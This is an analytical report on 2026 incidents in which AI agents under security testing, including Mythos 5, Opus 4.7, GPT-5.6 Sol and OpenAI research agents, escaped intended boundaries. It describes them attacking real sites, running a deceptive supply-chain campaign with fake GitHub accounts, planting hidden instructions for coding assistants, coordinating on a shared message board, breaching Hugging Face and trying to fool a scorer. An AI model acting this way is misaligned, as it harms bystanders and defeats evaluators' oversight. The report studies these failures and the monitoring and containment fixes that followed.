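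Irregular defends some use of the internet in tests because real attackers use it, so a test without it is less realistic. But it has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

It also argues that the name collision shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could break in. This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't settle whether a more careful model would have left the site alone.

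### Was it an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", using "alignment failure" to mean that the model itself had acted against its developers' intentions. The argument for this view was that the models had a false description of their surroundings, used an internet connection that had been left open by mistake, and kept to the task they had been given.

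Two of the three models did not stop when the description began to look wrong. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only the internal research model stopped by itself. Anthropic noted that this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had faced different tasks and evidence, and Mythos 5 and the internal research model had only one run each.

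The July evidence already made the July claim doubtful for Opus 4.7. The agent had written that the target was real, so a false belief that the target was simulated can't excuse it. The remaining excuse, that the agent thought it had permission, is weaker.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the strong version of its claim. It conceded that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It now says the models had two faults: they tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It reached this view partly through experiments in which it cut off a transcript at a chosen point, changed something, and had the model continue from there many times.

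| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the systems were real | Kept acting outside its sandbox about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never published by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of continuations |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record showing a long-established business | Engaged with the real site in 67% of continuations, against 69% before |
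| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Engaged in none |
| Internal research model | Nothing: replayed from the point where it had stopped | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Added permission to end a broken task without penalty | Ended it every time within four turns of finding the target gone |

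The result for the internal research model undercuts the most reassuring part of the July report, because the model's decision to stop may have been luck. The decision did depend on evidence, since none of the continuations stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one. Anthropic adds that a small chance of stopping can build up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning leads it to continue at each decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

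The strongest evidence against an innocent mistake comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the run, piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Extra evidence, added just before the model committed to the package, raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the extra evidence. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

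An agent that thinks it might be about to attack a stranger, and does so anyway, is reckless even if it thinks a simulation is more likely. That applies here even though the model may still have thought a simulation more likely until the explicit line about the public internet removed its doubt.

By contrast, more proof that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, but telling it plainly that access was forbidden stopped it. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation for a real company's system. Apparently it could work out that it lacked authorisation but hadn't checked. Clear instructions about scope would probably have prevented these attacks, which supports the operational explanation, but we also want an agent to ask before deleting a stranger's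 data.

Anthropic also compared different models in the same situation. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package, it held back in about 23% of continuations, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. However, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the internal research model attacked its neighbours. In a simulated security task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, since the software that ran the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. In this task, the models were also right to believe that their surroundings were fake.

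Part of the difference between the models may come from training. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It released a version without this training because employees found that version more usable and the company suspected that the training made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake, although it has found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

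Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the internet connection had been closed. The July claim was therefore correct if "operational failure" means that the evaluators could have prevented the harm without changing the model. But it was wrong as an explanation of why Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 kept going, and it explains the research model's behavior only slightly better. It fits the early Opus 4.6 best, although Anthropic has studied that run in less depth.

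Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on its own models to grade the results. METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from other periods. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could usefully examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question it has said such investigations should answer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

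### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more. Outside testers who receive models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
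- The model under test first tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, so that people can find the holes.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope follows each run live, ends it if the agent oversteps, and alerts a person.

The rule about solutions is sensible, but it would not have caught the loss of either target, because both were available at the start. One expired after a day and the agent disabled the other, so the tester would also have to check that the target stays available during the run. The experiment with the internal research model also supports Raftari's advice to give agents a permitted way to end a run, as long as someone has tested that it works.

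Anthropic also asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to misread what it finds. Better wording may not be enough in a long run, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. In a run with 1,800 actions, an instruction given at the start ends up much further back than three turns.

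This makes the live monitor more important. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the explanations and showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Hiding them isn't a general solution, because the same monitor caught the internal research model only because of what that model had written about the harm. A simpler alarm, triggered by any connection to a public address, would help in both cases, since such a connection in a test that is supposed to be closed means that something has gone wrong, however the agent interprets it.

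## Internet access granted on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

On July 25, 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a security test in which agents could use the open internet. Unlike in Irregular's tests, where the connection was a mistake, AISI gave its agents access on purpose so that they could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a human attacker. By July 28, agents had tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software and had lied to the people who questioned it.

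### The test and its boundary

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with one it already used. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs on the two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and the other five models made 44. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks.

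The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI intended to authorise attacks only inside the range. Agents had to infer this limit while they had a working internet connection that they were plainly supposed to use for something.

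No agent needed to escape its sandbox to reach the internet, because AISI had not built the sandbox to block internet access. AISI intended there to be a trust boundary between the range and the rest of the world, but no control enforced it.

### A stranger's project

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent in the worst run tried permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the target system got its software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and review one another's changes. So it planned a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it uses.

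The agent picked the wrong software to infect. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that a developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its sandbox's network records. The agent inferred from this that it could take over the target by infecting myNetwork, one of the developer's open-source projects, but the developer had no connection to the test.

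The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented identity and proposed a change containing malicious code to myNetwork. It emailed the maintainer and another developer, and some of the emails carried harmful downloads. In a bug report on a second project by the same developer, it hid instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the proposed change and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this, then replaced the harmful code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. It also used a second fake account to post a favourable review. In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that it would look independent. Demir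 told Reuters that the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to Demir's sandbox while he was checking the code. This is a narrow idea of harm, because it leaves out the time Demir spent defending someone else's project against a government test he knew nothing about, and the campaign of deception the maintainer had to deal with. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. If Demir had run the code on his ordinary computer, the agent could have reached his files.

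Demir and the maintainer kept the code out of the project, but according to XenoSpectrum, the agent kept attacking until it had used up its tokens. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours. AISI's security team did not notice a problem until the morning of July 28, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. By then, some of the activity may have been going on for up to three days.

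Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It suspended access to four models across the organisation and contacted GitHub, the models' developers and the people the agents had targeted. But the alert was triggered by the agent's use of Tor, and an agent that used only ordinary connections might not have set it off.

It is unclear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Even so, the agent apparently decided that the developers were part of the exercise. In one of Irregular's tests, the same model had instead taken the date 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were staged, and it carried on in both tests.

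### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Most of the actions were part of the campaign against myNetwork or were connected to it, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The main kinds were as follows, roughly from most to least serious.

| Action | Who was at risk | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
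| Malicious change to a real project, with fake identities to support it | The maintainer and the project's users | Demir gave a warning and the maintainer closed the request |
| Deceptive emails and harmful files | Two developers | AISI found no sign of success |
| Hidden instructions for AI coding assistants | Developers who use such assistants | Demir found one set while looking into the proposed change |
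| Malicious code in the agent's own GitHub projects | Anyone who downloaded it | GitHub suspended the account, and the agent appealed |
| A server with attack code, open to the internet (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Systems that might have connected to it | The set-up did not work |
| Accounts and messages that agents left for one another | Mainly the evaluator, whose results they affected | Later agents used them |

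Anthropic later examined eight other Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them and tried to plant instructions for an AI code reviewer in five. In August, AISI had written that no agent tried to attack its systems. The password guessing is hard to reconcile with that statement, unless AISI considers the agent's own machine part of the exercise.

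Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, the true rate on this task is plausibly between 11% and 35% for Mythos 5 and between 0.5% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub in which it offered to cooperate and gave instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. If one agent opens an account and four others find and misuse it, the evaluator counts five runs, but the last four might have stayed in scope without the first. The true rate for agents that have nothing from earlier agents to reuse could therefore be well below 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol's other action doesn't appear to have involved the token, so the model's count might have been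 the same without the token.

The other five models did nothing of this kind in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. If the runs were split equally, each model had about nine. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

### Weighing the causes

AISI says the agents were trying to complete the task, and it names several contributing factors. Of these, only the open internet connection was necessary for every attack on an outsider. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open network and no classifiers attacked real targets, and the Hugging Face case had already served as a public warning.

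AISI had no system that checked each action as it happened and could block it. This lack of monitoring explains why the agents could continue for so long, but not why they started.

The prompts had two problems. First, they had no rule about the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told not to deceive strangers. Second, some agents on the newer, harder range received the prompt for the older one by mistake. That prompt forbade using the network they needed for the intended solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions.

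But AISI also found agents that took unsanctioned action even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The mix-up was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, though it may have made it more common. Comparing runs with and without the faulty prompt would be more informative than the overall rate. According to XenoSpectrum, ten Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt, which leaves 33 without it. If five of the nine runs with unsanctioned actions came from the faulty group, the rates would be 50% with the fault and 12% without it, which would suggest that the mix-up mattered. If only two did, the rates would be almost the same, at 20% and 21%, and the mix-up would seem irrelevant.

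In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded from AISI's published prompt that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes. He is right about internet access, which no written rule covered, but too generous to Mythos 5 overall. In seven of the ten runs with the faulty prompt, the agent tried to attack the network that the prompt had put off limits. The attempts endangered nobody because that network was inside the range, but they show that a written limit did not reliably restrain the model.

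AISI also lists the agents' persistence, though its instructions partly asked for it. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's article, quotes the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". This instruction is reasonable for a test of maximum ability, but it makes it harder to attribute the persistence purely to the model.

The model still mattered a great deal, because all seven had internet access and nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one of them. Blocking internet access would have protected the developers from every model in the test, but replacing that one model with another would probably have prevented most of what happened.

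### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that can flag or block actions, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that the intended route works. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security.

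Evaluators at AISI must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber tests, even though those were the tests in which it asked agents to carry out attacks.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review of the incident, but in late October that review was still to come, according to XenoSpectrum. The review is separate from METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents at Anthropic. Without the review, the public evidence on the July runs comes mainly from the organisation that ran the test and the companies whose models misbehaved.

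AISI also lost some access to new models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld one from AISI before release.

### How much realism a test needs

AISI had a serious reason to allow internet access. Real attackers use it, so a test without it may understate what a criminal could do with the same model, as Irregular also argues. AISI adds that it exists to uncover dangerous behaviour before wider deployment, and this behaviour would not have appeared in a closed range with nobody to deceive.

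The discovery was valuable, but it does little to justify the set-up. AISI hadn't designed the test to study deception, had no controls for it, and had no consent from the people the agents deceived.

The need for tools justifies much less access than AISI gave. An evaluator can copy common software onto a local server, or allow downloads from a short list of addresses. Agents don't have to open accounts, send email or publish code to install a program. These limits make the test somewhat less realistic, because nobody can predict every tool or document an agent will want. But the evaluator can add a missing tool and repeat the run, which is better than risking an attack on a stranger that she can't undo.

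AISI's later work suggests that offline tests can still measure a lot. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. It ran every test offline. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful agents built or repaired their own tools. This weakens AISI's original reason for internet access, at least for the strongest models.

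Zero Energy was not fully realistic either. It had no security staff to respond to the attack, no real users and no cloud services, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in its virtual machines. A misconfigured router also let agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. This mistake made the test a weaker measure of breaking in from outside than AISI intended, but it put no bystanders at risk because the internet was off.

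### Deception without bystanders

An ordinary offline range has no software maintainers, so it can't show whether an agent would deceive one. In September AISI tested this in a simulation with imitation developers and open-source projects. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an isolated environment without internet access, in which GPT-6 Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts and continued from there. The model therefore started at the point where an agent might look for another way in. As in July, the cyber classifiers were off.

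According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, much as Mythos 5 had done to Demir.

Comparing the September figures with the July rates would be misleading, because in July AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, and the agents had not started from a summary of failures. The September figures are better for comparing the three OpenAI models, but they reflect both willingness and skill. A model that tries the attack in half its runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts would score 5%, as would one that tries in 5% of its runs and always succeeds. GPT-6 Astra is by far the strongest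 of the three at security tasks, so part of its lead may come from succeeding more often when it tries. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that GPT-6 Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the other two, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

AISI also used the simulation to test a fix suggested by the July incident. It changed the instructions to list certain local systems as in scope and everything else as out of scope. Even so, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. An explicit scope may well help, as Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 indicate, but evaluators can't rely on it alone.

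GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the other models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The environment was partly to blame, because nobody was there to say no. It would be safer to automatically refuse any request to go beyond the scope. But an agent that suspects no person has read its request has little reason to treat the reply as approval.

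These results appear to conflict with OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket, a software security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out independent findings of simulated attacks, although OpenAI's longer report included them. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model may respect limits more often in everyday coding and less often in a security exercise where its permitted options have failed. AISI's result is more relevant to an evaluator planning such an exercise.

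The simulation's main weakness is that a model may notice it. An agent might hold back because it suspects a test, or go further because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the real rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. AISI and Anthropic disagree over a similar question about the July incident. In October both published analyses in which newer models showed far less of Mythos 5's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

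AISI considers information from earlier incidents a valuable basis for tests like this one and believes it can scale up the method substantially. The method works for failures that somebody has already seen. AISI calls the problem of finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

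## Shared services as a way out: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by mistake and AISI's on purpose. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through a service that OpenAI had set up so that they wouldn't need one, and in July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### One service for every run

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and sometimes a browser, and controlled the network separately from the container. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a cache with central controls. Many tasks need software packages, which normally come from public registries. To avoid connecting thousands of containers to those registries, OpenAI ran an internal package service, JFrog Artifactory, that fetched packages from the internet and passed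 them to the containers.

This is a sensible way to supply software, but it gave every run access to the same service, which could reach the internet. Many runs logged in with the same credential. METR and Redwood Research add that the service does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what other agents had downloaded.

Agents tested in separate sandboxes may still share a service that fetches approved files from the internet. Even if each sandbox is secure, an agent may be able to use that service to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes or to fetch things it was not meant to provide.

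On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly from its sandbox. The agent then went through the package service instead. An evaluator who tested only whether the sandbox could open a web page would have wrongly concluded that it was isolated.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs came from training, in which a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and rewards for success reinforce the behaviour that led to it. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but it left a file there.

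Four days later, another agent was missing a database file it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the package service asking for it. By May 13, other agents had found notes like this one and were adding their own. The shared credential already let them write to the service, so they didn't have to break into anything.

On May 26, agents used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw signs of the message board and the forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

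By late June the same thing was happening in tests. ExploitGym is a security evaluation in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must produce a working attack that retrieves a flag. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. Staff let the test continue after the alert on June 27. By then they had traced the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

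Break-ins are normal in a security test, so responders who had traced the activity to ExploitGym could reasonably think they had explained it. They also needed to check the target, because the agents were assigned to attack a practice program, not the package service.

The test ran for another week. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the package service down, which itself counts as damage to the evaluator's infrastructure. Responders investigating the outage found the administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

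The earliest runs that METR and Redwood reviewed started around 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI's log shows agents back on the internet at six minutes past midnight. The rebuild had erased the old message board, but agents could still write to the service without logging in, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had started a new board.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but kept the arrangement that made it dangerous. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in the product. With that many flaws in one service, fixing the first was unlikely to be enough. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI could have asked agents to try to break out of the rebuilt service under supervision, a check that Anthropic now requires of its outside testers.

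### The intrusion

On July 9 an agent took over an application that required no login, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The application gave the agents a more convenient base on the internet. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrative access across several clusters (groups of connected machines). OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

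Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort its security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on July 13. It later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It considered that they might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without any. It did not consider that the intrusion might have come from a laboratory's own safety test. Companies should probably include tests run by other organizations in their threat models.

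Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI had turned off the equivalent filters for its agents, so the filters hindered only the defence in this incident.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials. By then agents had returned to attacking OpenAI and were gaining administrator control of a research cluster. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's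 package service. OpenAI made its role public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The alert that led to the discovery came from the later attack on OpenAI's own machines. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have first heard about the breach from Hugging Face.

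The table sets out each stage with the boundary that failed and the control that was missing.

| Stage | Boundary that failed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| May: agents leave notes for one another | Between separate runs | Separate credentials and storage for each run |
| May 26: agents get online | Between the package service and the internet | A short list of addresses the service may contact |
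| June 26: agents gain administrator control | Between ordinary users and administrators of the service | A rule that such a takeover ends the test |
| July 8: agents get online again | Between the rebuilt service and the internet | A supervised escape attempt before the restart |
| July 9–10: agents use outsiders' accounts and software | Between the test and third parties | An alarm on any connection to an unapproved address |
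| July 11–13: agents enter Hugging Face | Between files that users upload and the servers that process them | Isolated processing, and credentials that open less |
| July 19: agents take over an OpenAI cluster | Between the package service and the machines beneath it | Separate machines and keys for anything that agents can reach |

Of these seven controls, Hugging Face could have supplied only the sixth and OpenAI the other six. The second would have blocked the route the agents used in July.

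### What the independent investigators could see

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

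OpenAI chose which dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information from it. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. The review did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster or the quality of OpenAI's response, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of these.

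At first the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, that matched a simple search for contact with the message board. This improved the sample, because transcripts picked for signs of an attack can't show how many agents saw the board and took no part in the attack.

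The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about the agents' goals.

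About 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but withheld the exact number. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Yet among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

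The board probably turned some ordinary agents into attackers. Agents took assignments from other agents, and some ran experiments that would ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the result. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised an action as unauthorised, after which another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way around their tasks, so they were not a random sample. An evaluator could separate the board's influence from this selection effect by running a closed replica, giving a randomly chosen half of the agents access to a board, and comparing them with the other half.

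The board also made the test's results hard to interpret. As in AISI's test, the runs were not independent, because later agents started with the discoveries of earlier ones. Some agents also abandoned their own tasks to help the group. A score from such a run is weak evidence of what one agent can do.

### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

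Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without attacking the target program. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the correct flag wouldn't be enough because the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, including altering the record of their own actions, and hoped that data from other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked.

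The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is weak evidence by itself, because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail and the categories overlap, since an agent might want the record of another run for either reason.

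OpenAI's own account contains better evidence for the METR and Redwood reading. OpenAI wrote in its August post that most agents already had the correct flag and carried on because they believed it was insufficient. Those agents had no need to steal the answer. OpenAI's explanation fits the first day better, when agents were asking one another for evaluation material stored on Hugging Face.

An evaluator can guard against agents that look for solutions by keeping the solutions off the internet, but this doesn't stop agents that try to study the scorer.

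The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it on the first evening and passed. If OpenAI had told them this, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but their high scores would have been meaningless. The scorer needs to check how the agent got the flag, and the test environment needs to prevent the agent from attacking anyone to fool the scorer.

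### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

We can compare the two groups per task:

- Never solved: 0.93 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.0047 of the discussion per task.
- Solved at least once: 0.07 ÷ 700 = 0.0001 of the discussion per task.

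The ratio is about 47. OpenAI's wording suggests that it counted distinct tasks. In that case, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700, even if they discussed all 198. If OpenAI counted mentions instead, a few tasks that agents discussed repeatedly could account for most of the 93%, and the figure would be weaker evidence of how many tasks led agents to the board.

The ratio also mixes the effect of having an impossible task with the effect of running longer. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while an agent with an impossible task keeps going and has more time to find the board. Suppose agents with solvable tasks finished after two hours and the rest ran for 48. The second group would have 24 times as long to find the board, so its tasks would be only about twice as likely to come up per hour. OpenAI doesn't give the run times needed to separate the two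 effects. It found that agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often, which suggests that time matters a lot.

According to METR and Redwood, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. If the same share holds for the tasks, about 270 to 360 are impossible as written. Yet OpenAI's models had passed all but 198, and those aren't necessarily all impossible. The estimate may be too high, or the models may have passed dozens of impossible tasks by some other route, which a scorer that checks only the flag would have counted as success.

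Tasks that no model has solved show when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't, and a test without them soon stops being informative. It is better to remove only those for which nobody has demonstrated a solution. This rule is difficult to apply to ExploitGym, since even experts can't always tell whether a weakness is exploitable.

In doubtful cases, giving the agent a permitted way to end the run would help, as it did with Anthropic's research model. Evaluators could also reserve the longest budgets for tasks with a known solution.

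### How much was the environment, and how much the model?

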